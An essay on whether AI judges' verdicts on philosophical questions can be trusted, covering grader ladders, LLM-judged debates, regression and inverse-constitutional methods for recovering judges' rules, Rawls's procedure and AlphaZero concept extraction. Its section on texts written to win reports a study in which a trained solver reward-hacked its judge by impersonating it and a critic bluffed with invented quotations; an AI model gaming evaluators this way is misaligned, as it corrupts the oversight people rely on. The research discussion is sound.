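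Truths about values may not fit together like this. Queloz's argument depends on pluralism, the view that there are many separate values and that some conflicts between them can't be explained away. Suppose a friend asks a critic for an honest opinion of a dull novel that the friend spent ten years writing. The critic ought to tell the truth, because honesty matters, but also ought not to, because kindness matters. According to pluralists, both claims can be true, and whichever value the critic puts first, there is reason to regret neglecting the other. When two beliefs about geography conflict, at least one is wrong, and people should be less confident in both until they find the error. Pluralists think a conflict between values may involve no error, and the critic has to judge which value is more important in this case.

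Shulman's plan would select the AI that does best on checkable questions, and that AI will probably be very good at removing contradictions. If pluralists are right, removing contradictions in ethics might remove truths. Queloz makes a similar criticism of an attempt to extract moral requirements from a language model, because the researchers filtered the requirements for consistency.

Many philosophers reject pluralism, and regret isn't decisive evidence for it. Somebody who thinks only happiness matters can still regret the unhappiness caused by the best available choice. A pluralist can also describe the conflict without contradiction, saying that honesty counts in favour of telling the truth and kindness counts against it. A consistent AI could accept both statements, but it would still have to weigh honesty against kindness, and success in physics doesn't obviously help with that. The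 objection also applies only to questions about values. The dispute about Aunt Dahlia is about what follows from what, and truths of that kind do form a system.

### A ladder of judges

Bentham's Bulldog also proposes an "escalating ladder". Human philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, and developers use the grades to produce AIs that are somewhat better at philosophy than the graders. Those AIs grade the next generation, which grades the one after it. The plan relies on good philosophy being easier to recognise than to produce. Many people can see that Derek Parfit's work is excellent, but very few could have written it. The graders should reward skill rather than agreement with their own views.

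The post mentions two ways this could fail. At some level, an AI might no longer be able to recognise philosophy better than its own, and the ladder would end there. Or greater skill might not lead to a single answer. If the ideal Kantian is as good a philosopher as the ideal utilitarian, better and better philosophers could go on disagreeing. As a check, the post suggests training several different AIs as graders and trusting the answers on which their successors converge. But AIs that learned from the same philosophers and similar text would probably share many mistakes, as today's models do, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seemed.

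Small errors could also build up. If each generation preserved 95% of what was good about the previous generation's standards, ten generations would preserve only about 60% (0.95¹⁰). Real losses wouldn't be this regular, but they would be hard to notice, because the human philosophers would soon be unable to check the grades. Bentham's Bulldog doesn't claim that any of these plans is sure to work, and gives perhaps a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions.

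### Two people arguing before a model

In *LLM-judged policy debates*, the economist Robin Hanson makes a proposal that people could try today. He starts by observing that models usually give the conventional view when asked about a policy, although they can also report many expert findings that conflict with it. They don't address the conflict unless somebody points it out.

In the draft process, two debaters agree on a claim and on a model to judge it. All three write initial positions of under about 100 words each, perhaps with a score from 0 to 100. Each debater then submits an analysis of up to about 2,000 words citing expert results, and the model replies with its own analysis and a new position. After three rounds, the model's latest position is the verdict. The participants can agree in advance on a framework, such as economic efficiency, so they don't have to argue about it during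 the debate.

This would give readers something to check as well as a verdict. If the model's score for a claim about rent control moved from 35 to 70 after one debater cited a particular study, readers would know to look up that study. The organisers could also repeat the debate without the study to test whether it caused the change.

One reader worried that models are too easy to manipulate, so the debates would become "a game of magic phrases". Another thought that models agree too readily with the last thing they read, which would give the last speaker a major advantage. Hanson's process partly avoids this, since both debaters have the same deadline and the model replies only afterwards. But a debater who waited until the last minute could still answer the other's text, so the organisers should keep submissions hidden until the deadline. One text also has to come first in the model's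 prompt, so they should have the model judge each debate twice, with the texts in both orders.

Experiments on debate have had mixed results. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) review the earlier ones in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In the first studies, debates between people didn't significantly help human judges answer questions about long texts, but a later study with strong human debaters found a benefit. Debates between models helped when the debaters had information the judge lacked, and results were less clear when they had no such information.

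In their own experiment, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model to solve competition-style maths problems, using rewards from a weaker judge. The solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% when the judge saw only its solutions, and at 74.7% when the judge also saw a critique by another copy of the solver. Rewarding the solver for correct answers gave 77.3%, so the critiques closed about 45% of the gap. The gain is small, and it comes from maths, where a critic can often point to a definite mistake. In debates about policy or philosophy, there may be no such mistake.

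### What an accurate verdict can leave out

Some objections to bare verdicts would remain even if the judge were usually right. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, describes philosophy as partly a way of extending human concepts to unfamiliar cases. Someone with settled views about cruelty and medical research may still have to work out whether experimenting on pigs is acceptable. People do this by adjusting their judgements about cases and their general principles until the two fit together, a state that John Rawls called reflective equilibrium.

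Carlsmith thinks some of these questions may have no objectively correct answer. People may still care a lot about how someone extends their concepts to new cases, and want it done in a way they would endorse on reflection. Instead of honesty, a model might have a slightly different concept, which Carlsmith calls "schmonesty", and agree with people about all the familiar cases but not the new ones. Its record on familiar cases wouldn't reveal the difference, and people most need help with the new cases.

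Bentham's Bulldog argues that the problem would be easier if moral truth depended on what people would value under certain conditions, because an AI could check that. But a fair check may be impossible. Carlsmith imagines an AI that can tell that people's answer to a question would depend on how it presented the question. Asking them wouldn't settle anything, because the AI's choice of presentation would decide the answer. Carlsmith doesn't rule out relying on AIs for philosophy and expects advanced ones to be capable of doing it in a human-like way, but thinks the main difficulty is getting them to do so. A verdict without reasons gives people very little evidence of whether an AI has reasoned that way.

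Queloz raises a different problem, about decisions. Someone may know that every relevant consideration favours staying in town to look after a parent, and still have to decide whether to stay. An adviser can say what the considerations favour, but only the person can settle what is most important to them and act on it. This limits what a verdict on a practical question can do, but it doesn't make the verdict less likely to be true. The same limit applies to a wise friend who explains all their reasons.

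Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, argues that if a human expert wrote a text, that is some evidence that its view is worth thinking about, even if a model could have produced exactly the same words. In a July 2026 post, quoted in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*, he says that readers have limited time and can't check every detail, so they need evidence about the quality of the evidence in front of them. He adds that experts' choice of words reflects sensitivities they may not be aware of. One reader of the post described struggling with difficult passages by Claude and, unlike with human authors, having no confidence that they made sense.

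The argument applies with more force to bare verdicts. A patient reader can assess the arguments in a text no matter who wrote it, but the letter "A" contains no argument, so its value as evidence depends entirely on where it came from. Schwitzgebel's case also rests on the claim that human experts think better than language models. If models came to pick sound objections more often than philosophers do, the same reasoning would favour the model's verdict. Authorship also matters less when there is other evidence of quality. Another reader pointed out that publication in the journal *Ethics* is such strong evidence that a paper is worth reading that it hardly matters whether a person wrote it.

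A judge can also match people's moral verdicts without reasoning about morality. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, compare this to a system that perfectly predicts how people answer maths questions. The system would repeat common mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, so it wouldn't be good at maths. Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues (2026), in *Nature*, raise the related worry that models may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it, which they call the facsimile problem. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of them works, they argue that proof of moral competence is probably the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale. A reliabilist can agree, because a judge that responds to what makes an action wrong is more likely to keep its good record in cases unlike those in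 the test.

Few existing tests would show whether it does. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 studies of models' moral competence. All but one asked for verdicts, 33 asked for justifications, and only three tested whether a model could tell when it needed more information. Almost all of the studies described cases in a way that already highlighted what was morally relevant.

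Kilov and colleagues tested how much this highlighting helps. Six models from 2024 and early 2025 and a group of non-experts analysed 12 published cases, and 590 people compared the answers in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the non-experts on any of five measures, and several did better. The researchers then used 12 new cases without morally loaded language, in which the relevant facts were mixed with irrelevant ones. On these cases, three of the six models were significantly worse than the non-experts at identifying the relevant facts. The Bradley-Terry estimates imply that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chance of beating the human answer on this measure fell from about 53% to 41%.

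The drop is modest, and newer models may not show it. The researchers also compared the models with the best human answer to each case rather than a typical one. Professional philosophers did no better than non-experts on the new cases, so the people comparing the answers may have missed some of what makes a moral analysis good. Still, the result is relevant to any pairwise verdict on philosophical positions, because whoever writes the positions has already chosen which considerations to include. A judge with a good record on well-prepared pairs could overlook the most important consideration if neither position mentions it.

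### Texts written to win

A judge's good record can also stop being a reliable guide once people write texts to please that judge. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts only 2% of bad arguments. Somebody writes 100 versions of one bad argument, shows them to the judge, and publishes a version that it accepts. If the judge's errors on the versions are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Real versions would resemble one another, which lowers the chance, but the writer could also learn from each rejection, which raises it. The judge is still as accurate as before on ordinary texts, but its verdict on the published version is wrong.

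Training a model on a judge's verdicts does the same thing on a much larger scale. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the solver was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers did not train. The judge assessed each solution eight times, and the solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour. Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and did so in about 90% of cases by 30% of the way through training. It also used authoritative language and declared problems flawed. During training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

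With a critic, the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak. Kenton and colleagues consider this more important than the two extra percentage points. But the critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left little room to explain a subtle error. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post with the same title as the paper, report that the critic still used capital letters and insisted that solutions contained a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". They think the critic has an advantage because it can adapt its attack to the solution, while the solver must prepare for any attack. Hanson's debates could have the same problem if one side sees the other's text first.

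When Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, the judge was easier to exploit and its verdicts became unreliable sooner. The critic often bluffed, for example by inventing quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply to the critique brought the solver's accuracy close to what it had been with the stronger judge and no reply.

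Pairwise verdicts didn't help either. The solver learned to exploit them faster than verdicts on single solutions, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. The researchers had hoped that seeing a correct solution would make it harder for a wrong one to fool the judge. The experiment shows that comparing two texts doesn't by itself stop the judge from being fooled, but it was a preliminary test on maths problems and doesn't show that pairwise verdicts are always easier to exploit.

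Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong optimisation will find flaws in any fixed judge, however intelligent. In maths, researchers who have the correct answers can see accuracy fall while the judge's approval rises. In philosophy, they would see only the rising approval. Anyone who uses a judge to improve a philosophical text therefore needs a separate assessor, preferably a person, because another model may share the first judge's mistakes.

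## Recovering a stated rule from many verdicts

Anyone who can state the rule behind a model's verdicts no longer has to take each verdict on trust. They can criticise the rule, look for cases where it goes wrong, and apply it without the model. Psychologists worked out how to infer such rules from human experts' judgments decades before language models existed.

### Fitting a formula to an expert

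Regression describes each case by a few numbers and finds the weights that best reproduce an expert's judgements from them. It doesn't require the expert's explanation or the right answers.

Suppose a judge compares five pairs of objections, and somebody has already rated every objection for clarity and depth. For each pair, the table shows A's lead over B on both ratings (negative when B is ahead) and the score from the fitted formula.

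| Pair | Clarity | Depth | Verdict | Formula's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | +2 | A | +1.37 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | B | −0.69 |
| 3 | −2 | 0 | B | −0.57 |
| 4 | +2 | −2 | B | −0.23 |
| 5 | +1 | −1 | A | −0.11 |

A verdict for A counts as +1 and a verdict for B as −1. The weight for clarity is the sum of each clarity lead times its verdict, divided by the sum of the squared leads. That gives (2 + 1 + 2 − 2 + 1) / (4 + 1 + 4 + 4 + 1) = 4/14, or 0.29. The same steps give 4/10, or 0.40, for depth. This shortcut works because the products of the two leads add up to zero in these pairs. Otherwise a program has to solve for both weights together. The formula is then 0.29 × clarity + 0.40 × depth, and a positive result is a verdict for A.

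The rule reproduces four of the five verdicts. In both pair 4 and pair 5, A's advantage in clarity equals its disadvantage in depth, so no fixed weights can make B win one and A win the other. Either one verdict was a slip, or the judge follows a more complicated rule, such as ignoring small differences in depth.

Five verdicts are far too few to tell. If the judge had picked A in pair 4, the weight for clarity would be 0.57 and the weight for depth exactly zero. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, recommends 15 to 20 cases per feature before relying on fitted weights instead of equal ones, or 30 to 40 verdicts here.

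### Why the formula can beat the expert

In *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970), 29 clinical psychologists used 11 scores from a personality questionnaire to judge whether each of 861 psychiatric patients was psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a formula to each psychologist's judgements without using the patients' diagnoses. 86% of the formulas matched the diagnoses better than the psychologists they were fitted to. When he fitted the formulas to only a seventh of the patients and tested them on the rest, 79% still did.

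The explanation is that experts are inconsistent. A tired or distracted psychologist may judge the same profile differently on different days, and errors that have nothing to do with the patient make the judgements less accurate. Over hundreds of cases these errors mostly cancel out in the fitted weights, and the formula then applies those weights the same way every time. But the formula also loses any real pattern that the expert notices and a weighted sum can't express. Goldberg writes the difference in accuracy, measured as correlation with the diagnoses, as

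$$r_{\text{formula}} - r_{\text{expert}} = G R_e (1 - R_s) - C\sqrt{1 - R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1 - R_s^2}$$

Here $R_e$ is how well the best possible weighted sum predicts the diagnoses, $R_s$ is how well a weighted sum predicts the expert, and $G$ is how closely those two sums agree. $C$ measures how far the expert's departures from the formula reflect insight rather than noise. For the average psychologist, the gain from consistency was 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.23, or about 0.07, and the loss of insight was about 0.05. So the formulas did slightly better, with an average correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.28 for the psychologists.

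Averaging the judgements of all 29 psychologists did better still (0.35), and fitting a formula to that average didn't improve it (0.33), presumably because averaging had already removed most of the noise. The same probably applies to a model judge's verdicts when they are averaged over many runs and both orders of presenting the two positions. Fitting a formula to those averages may not improve accuracy, but it gives people a rule they can read.

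A formula can predict outcomes well even if its weights reveal little about how the expert thinks. Dawes found that on Goldberg's task, random weights with the right signs did about as well as the psychologists' own weights (0.30), and equal weights did better (0.34). In a study of students predicting other students' grades, the correlations were 0.33 for the judges, 0.50 for their formulas, 0.51 for random weights and 0.60 for equal weights. Most of the benefit came from knowing which features matter and in which direction, and then adding them up consistently.

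### The same method on model judges

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to 21 model judges and about 50,000 pairs of chatbot answers. Each judge compared the answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity and level of detail, and separately gave an overall verdict. The fitted formulas predicted about 82% of a judge's overall verdicts from its attribute comparisons. Each judge's weights were nearly the same when fitted to different halves of the data, but they varied between judges. For instance, Gemma 4 31B weighted instruction-following above correctness, while Gemma 3 27B weighted empathy above correctness.

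Judges who disagreed about which answer was better often agreed about the answers' attributes. For one pair of answers about home workouts, 19 judges split 8 to 11 on which was better, although all 19 found the same answer more specific and 18 found the other answer more insightful. On average, two judges who picked different winners agreed on 86% of attribute comparisons. They agreed on only 64% of comparisons of factual accuracy, so some of their disagreement was about what the answers were like, not just about which attributes mattered.

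Cao and colleagues point out that the weights describe a judge's behaviour, not its internal computation. Nobody could apply 87 weights by hand, but a much shorter formula may do nearly as well. When Cao and colleagues fitted Qwen3.5-27B's attribute comparisons to outside labels instead of its own verdicts, six attributes gave 73.3% accuracy, compared with 74.3% for all 87.

### From verdicts to written principles

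Regression needs somebody to choose the features first. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, get a language model to propose them. The name comes from Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with feedback based on a written list of principles, or constitution. The inverse method starts from choices and works back to a list:

1. A model reads a pair of texts and the verdict on them, and proposes principles that would explain the verdict, such as "select the more polite output". It repeats this for many pairs.
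2. A program groups the candidate principles by similarity of meaning.
3. The program picks one principle at random from each group and drops the rest as near-duplicates.
4. A model applies each remaining principle to every pair, and records whether it favours the first text, favours the second or is irrelevant.
5. The program drops principles that don't help to reproduce the verdicts or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the others by correct minus incorrect votes and keeps the top few.

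Findeis and colleagues tested the final list by giving it to a model and counting how many verdicts the model reproduced on new pairs. With ordinary human preferences this test shows little, because the model mostly agrees with people even without a list, so they also ran it with the human choices reversed. GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed choices without a list and 66% with a list drawn from 65 other pairs, which shows that the list contained information about the choices.

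The same difficulty arises when the verdicts come from a model. GPT-4o would probably reproduce most of its own verdicts even with a useless list, so a different model or a person should test the list.

The first step is a weak point because the later steps discard bad principles but never improve them. Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, found that many candidates were far too specific, such as one for selecting the response that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. The original method reproduced 92% of the choices they had generated from five known principles, but only 61% of human preferences between similar answers.

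### A list is not yet a rule

Suppose the recovered principles favour accuracy, brevity and concrete examples. Answer X is more accurate, while answer Y is shorter and has an example. Y wins by majority vote, but X wins if accuracy takes priority. The list has no rule for choosing between these procedures, so a model given the list may use either one or bring in a preference of its own.

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how much it matters how a list of principles is applied. They used human preferences from three datasets and lists of up to 30 principles from six models, and applied each list in several ways. A model that read the whole list picked the same answer as a simple majority vote of the list's principles in only 73% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

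They then refined the principles by discarding weak candidates early and showing the model examples where a mediocre principle had failed, so that it could rewrite the principle. One refined principle asks for concrete details except when the user wants brevity, which builds part of the missing procedure into the principle itself. Agreement between the two methods rose to 78%. These are the accuracies on new pairs:

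| How the list is applied | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| A model reads the whole list | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote of the principles | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Most accurate principle that applies | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |

With the original principles, the model was about four points more accurate than a majority vote. Some of that advantage probably came from the model's own preferences rather than the principles. With the refined principles, the gap is within the margin of error, so people can use the transparent majority vote with little loss of accuracy. But all of these accuracies are modest, given that guessing would score 50%.

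The decision tree, a chart of questions that leads to an answer, did worst, perhaps because a small tree can't compute a majority vote. Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree needs at least $2^{(d-1)/2}$ endpoints to reproduce a majority vote of $d$ principles, which is 16,384 for 29 principles. If a judge adds up many weak considerations, a small tree can't reproduce its rule exactly.

Another open problem is how to tell whether a principle is good. In one example, the refined principles applied to more pairs and were right somewhat more often, but when a model used the list to judge pairs, its accuracy across all the datasets rose by only one point. A principle that is accurate on its own adds nothing if another principle already covers the same cases.

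Principles also don't transfer reliably between models. When two models both considered an original principle relevant, they agreed on which answer it favoured 72% of the time, compared with about 81% for one model asked twice. Refining the principles barely changed this. Different models also extracted different principles from the same data. DeepSeek v3.1's list included understanding the user's concern and staying in character, while GPT-4o-mini's included inviting the user to say more and giving practical advice. Their accuracies on new pairs were 65.7% and 66.0%, too close to favour either explanation.

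### When one ranking can't fit the verdicts

A formula that scores each position separately always ranks the positions in a single order. But the models that Chawla and colleagues tested often seemed to switch between several rankings, and no such formula could fully describe a model that does this, however many features it included.

The researchers also fitted a mixture of rankings to human answers to dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit. The ranking with the most weight (59%) favoured children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, favoured people of high status, such as doctors and executives, over children and pregnant women. Each is a moral view that somebody could state and criticise, but an average of the two would hide both.

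Extra rankings can also be mistakes. When DeepSeek-R1 14B compared the populations of 50 US cities, Denver came third in two of its rankings and 41st in the main one. Chawla and colleagues interpret such differing rankings as multiple values in moral tasks and as confusion in factual ones. That is plausible, but they haven't validated the separate rankings independently, and philosophy has no equivalent of census data for identifying the confused ones.

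A mixture also isn't a theory, because it shows how often the judge uses each ranking but not when. Someone who knows that a judge uses one ranking 60% of the time still can't predict the next verdict on which the rankings differ. To get a theory, they would have to find what makes the judge switch, such as a type of case, and add that to the rule. If they find nothing, they have several candidate theories and must choose between them on the merits.

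Some rules that people can state don't always produce a ranking. For example, a person might prefer whichever of two objections wins on more of three criteria. If the criteria rank the objections ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The rule is easy to apply to any two of these objections, but it can't identify the best of the three.

### Tests for a recovered rule

A rule should predict the judge's verdicts on new cases, whether it comes from a regression, a list of principles or the judge's report of its own weights. The majority vote of the original principles was right on 69.5% of the pairs that Clifford and colleagues used to build the lists, but on only 60.7% of new ones. A judge that goes against its own usual verdict 14% of the time limits any rule to 86% accuracy, so perfect prediction isn't a fair target. Some of the new cases should also be ones where the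 rule and simple alternatives predict different verdicts. If the deeper objection is always the longer one, "prefer depth" and "prefer length" will make the same predictions.

The answers should also hardly change when an experimenter rewords the rule, for example by replacing "insightful" with "perceptive", or restates the two positions. If they change a lot, the rule works only because of how a model reacts to particular words. Models disagree even when given identical principles, which suggests that many recovered principles would do badly on this test.

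Finally, a person who applies the rule without the model should get the same answer. Cao and colleagues had seven people assess 21 pairs of answers, chosen because models disagreed about them. Two people agreed on 93% of attribute comparisons but only 58% of overall winners. This small study suggests that people can apply single criteria similarly but need to be told how to combine them. A rubric that names criteria without weights doesn't tell them how, even if it was written before judging.

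The rule about Aunt Dahlia would probably pass, because people can usually agree on whether a premise states only that someone holds a belief or also that the belief is true. "Prefer the deeper objection" might not pass unless the rule also included a way to recognise depth.

### A rule that captures the judge's bias

The rule "prefer the longer objection" could predict a judge's verdicts, keep its meaning when reworded, and give everyone who applied it the same answer. It would then describe the judge correctly but be a bad theory of what makes an objection better. Regression removes random errors but keeps systematic ones. Goldberg quotes a warning by the psychologists Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a formula fitted to their judgments will reproduce it.

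Recovered principles can at least reveal such a bias. In one set of human preferences, Findeis and colleagues found that a principle favouring numbered lists matched the human choice in 73% of the cases where it applied. This doesn't prove that the lists caused the choices, since answers with numbered lists may also have been better in other ways.

Collecting more verdicts doesn't solve the problem. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, study the usual correction, which adds a bias term to the Bradley-Terry model. Leaving out order bias, the model is

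$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\big(\theta_a - \theta_b + c\,(x_a - x_b)\big)$$

where $\theta$ is an item's quality, $x$ is 1 if its text is elaborate and 0 if it is plain, $c$ is the judge's bonus for elaborate texts, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. Suppose the verdicts imply that elaborate objection X is worth 3 and plain objection Y is worth 2. X might really be worth 3, or it might be worth 1 and get a bonus of 2. Both accounts predict exactly the same verdicts against every other objection, provided all the elaborate ones get the same adjustment. On 48 sets of real verdicts, even 26 times as many comparisons gave no information about which account was right.

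A "debiased" score therefore depends on an assumption, usually that elaborate texts are no better on average than plain ones. Xu and colleagues made this true by building answers from true and false statements and choosing at random which answers to elaborate. Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts then identified 82% of the five best answers with the correction, compared with 50% without it. But when better answers tend to be more elaborate, the correction removes real differences in quality from the scores. In their simulations, it started to do harm once the correlation between quality and elaboration reached 0.22 to 0.60, depending on the set-up.

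Outside information can help distinguish a preference for length from a preference for quality. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that judges gave longer texts higher scores, but this link practically disappeared once the regression included separate reference scores. Apparently, the longer texts scored higher because they tended to be better. Without the reference scores, a recovered rule would have included a preference for length that looked just like a bias.

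Xu and colleagues suggest testing the correction on a small set of items with trusted labels (at least ten in their experiments), or showing the judge plain and elaborate versions of the same content. GPT-4o-mini preferred the elaborate version every time.

Expert ratings could serve as the trusted labels for objections to philosophical arguments, but experts would not agree on labels for whole positions such as utilitarianism. An experimenter can still write each position in two styles and remove the effect of style from the recovered rule, but that won't show whether the content the rule favors makes a position better.

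## How people have built theories from judgements nobody could explain

A rule that only reproduces a judge's verdicts also reproduces its mistakes, so a theory worth believing needs a way to tell when the rule is right and the verdict is wrong. Moral philosophers have worked on this problem for decades, because they also start from judgements that people make confidently but can't fully explain. More recently, researchers in chess, psychology and mathematics have started from the outputs of trained neural networks.

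### Rawls's procedure

Rawls (1951), in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, looked for a reasonable method of deciding between people's conflicting interests. He worked from considered judgements, which he said typically state which interest should win, given the facts of the case, without giving reasons.

Rawls began by choosing whose judgements to count. He defined a competent judge as someone who has at least normal intelligence, knows the relevant facts, looks for reasons on both sides, is willing to reconsider, tries to allow for personal biases, and can imagine what each interest means to the person who has it. He deliberately didn't require competent judges to hold any particular principles. If he had picked them for accepting a principle, their agreement with it would be no evidence in its favour.

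He then narrowed down the judgements. The judge must have nothing to fear or gain from the decision, must have looked into the facts of a real conflict and heard everyone's side, and must feel certain. Other competent judges must also decide similar cases the same way. The judge can reflect on the facts at length but must not reach the answer by consciously applying ethical principles, because a decision made by applying a principle can't fairly test that principle.

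The next step is to look for an "explication", a small set of principles in ordinary language that any competent person could apply to the same cases and get the same judgements. Rawls stressed that an explication is not a theory of what caused the judgements. A language model's verdicts might therefore be usable even if its rationales are wrong about what produced them, as long as the real cause wasn't something like order bias.

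One of Rawls's principles is that nobody's claim should lose out to another person's unless there is good evidence that satisfying it would directly and substantially interfere with the other claim. The Inquisition justified itself by arguing that heretics caused other people to be damned, which would be a substantial interference. But no ordinary evidence supports that belief, so under the principle the Inquisition acted unjustly. Someone who already felt sure that it was unjust now has a rule that gives the same answer and also applies to other cases of censorship.

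### When a principle corrects a judgement

Fitting the judgements was only the first of Rawls's four tests. Competent judges should also come to accept the principle after open discussion, and it should settle cases that had puzzled them, such as when punishment is justified. The fourth test is whether people keep believing the principle when it contradicts some of their judgements. For example, people often blame someone for a trait that person couldn't have changed by choosing differently. When told that this conflicts with a rule against condemning people for such traits, they often withdraw the blame and keep the rule. Rawls thought it desirable, though not essential, to explain why the rejected judgement had seemed right, for instance by finding a factual mistake or a bias behind it.

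The 1951 procedure already let principles correct some judgements. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls made adjusting principles and judgements to fit each other the core of the method, and called the result reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. The entry distinguishes a narrow version, which only smooths out a few irregularities in the starting judgements, from a wide one, in which people consider many rival principles and the arguments and background theories that bear on them, and may revise any judgement.

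Critics object that the starting judgements may be prejudices, and that making prejudices coherent doesn't make them true. Different people can also reach different equilibria, and so can one person at different times. The encyclopedia cites an experiment in which professional philosophers' judgements varied with the order and framing of the cases, and expertise in the topic didn't reduce the effect. Defenders reply that the method allows people to use such findings to discard the affected judgements. This works for known biases, but an undiscovered bias that everyone shares would probably survive.

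### Could a language model be a competent judge?

A language model meets some of Rawls's conditions more easily than a person does. A leading model is knowledgeable and intelligent enough, can list reasons on both sides, and has no money or reputation at stake in most disputes. But its training may have rewarded it for telling people what they like to hear, which is a kind of partiality.

For stability, an experimenter can keep only the verdicts that stay the same when the question is repeated and when the order of the positions is changed. The nearest substitute for the certainty Rawls required is a probability close to 0 or 1. Requiring this could exclude many verdicts, since the models that Wasson and colleagues tested mostly had weak preferences between moral wrongs. The judges whose verdicts changed with a made-up date, and whose rationales never mentioned it, clearly fail the condition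 that judges allow for their own biases.

Sympathy is the hardest condition for a model to meet. Rawls first asks whether the judge has experienced the goods at stake, and a model has presumably never been hungry or lost a friend. He let judges imagine interests they hadn't experienced, because nobody has experienced every human interest, but he was thinking of people who had experienced many of them. It isn't clear whether a model's ability to describe an interest well is enough.

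Rawls also excluded hypothetical cases and preferred ordinary ones that people have had a chance to think about. Most examples that philosophers use to test theories would fail this condition, as would most moral experiments on language models. To follow Rawls closely, an experimenter could collect real disputes, such as those between neighbours or colleagues, and ask the model whose claim should win.

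### Chess ideas from inside AlphaZero

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract knowledge from a DeepMind program that can't give reasons. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person.

For each board position, AlphaZero's network computes thousands of internal numbers, called activations. Schut and colleagues represented a concept as a direction among these numbers, which amounts to a list of weights, one per activation. To find the weights, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines that it considered and rejected. They looked for weights that were mostly zero but still gave the chosen line a higher weighted sum at every step $t$:

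$$v \cdot z_t^{+} > v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

Here $v$ is the list of weights, $z_t^{+}$ the activations in the chosen line and $z_t^{-}$ those in a rejected one. Suppose there are only three activations, (5, 2, 7) in the chosen line and (5, 2, 3) in the rejected line. The weights (0, 0, 1) give weighted sums of 7 and 3, so the third activation alone separates the two lines. The largest layer in the study had 16,384 activations.

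Most directions found this way are useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them:

1. They searched only board positions on which two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. This favoured ideas that the program had learned late in its training.
2. They checked whether each concept was teachable. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program on fewer than a fifth of the concept's board positions. It trained on some of them and took a test on others, and the researchers compared this with training on random board positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
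3. They checked for novelty by testing whether patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct the concept's weights better than patterns from human games could. This removed another 27.1% of what was left, so fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both filters.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of the surviving concepts. Each player first solved puzzles, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

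| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players went from 25% to 47% correct. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for that average, which seems too small. If each concept is treated as one observation, these results imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would still be unlikely to be pure chance, but the evidence is weaker than the published figure implies.

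There was also no control group of grandmasters, although the AI students had one in effect, since some of them trained on random board positions. The grandmasters' improvement could therefore come partly from learning to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that top players already look for non-obvious ideas and should be harder to influence in this way.

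The players seem to have been unable to state what they had learned. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a sensible square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move by Black, then retreated it to that same square. The pawn move weakens Black's king, so a few moves later White can sacrifice the queen and come out ahead. Without the pawn move, the sacrifice would lose. A second puzzle for the same concept involves a quiet queen move that prepares an unusual pawn sacrifice, and it is hard to see what the two puzzles have in common.

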